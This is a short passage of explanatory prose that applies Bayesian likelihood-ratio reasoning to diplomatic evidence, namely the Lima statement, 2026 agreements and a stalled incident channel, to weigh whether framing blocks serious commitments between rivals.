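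Treating the Lima statement as independent evidence would be a mistake, because Lima and the 2026 agreements may have a common explanation, such as two leaders wanting something to announce at a summit. The earlier example gave Lima a ratio of one fifth against the strong view, and multiplying that by the ratio of one third would lower the probability from 0.40 to about 0.04. If they do have a common explanation, the second agreement is weaker evidence than the first about whether framing blocks serious commitments.

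Later evidence could also raise the probability of the blocking view again. The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November 2026. If it is still closed a year after the September summit, and a reader thinks that outcome is one and a half times as likely under the blocking view as under its rivals, the probability rises from 0.18 to 0.25. A ratio of one and a half may be too high, because the symptom view also predicts that a channel between rivals will be slow to open.
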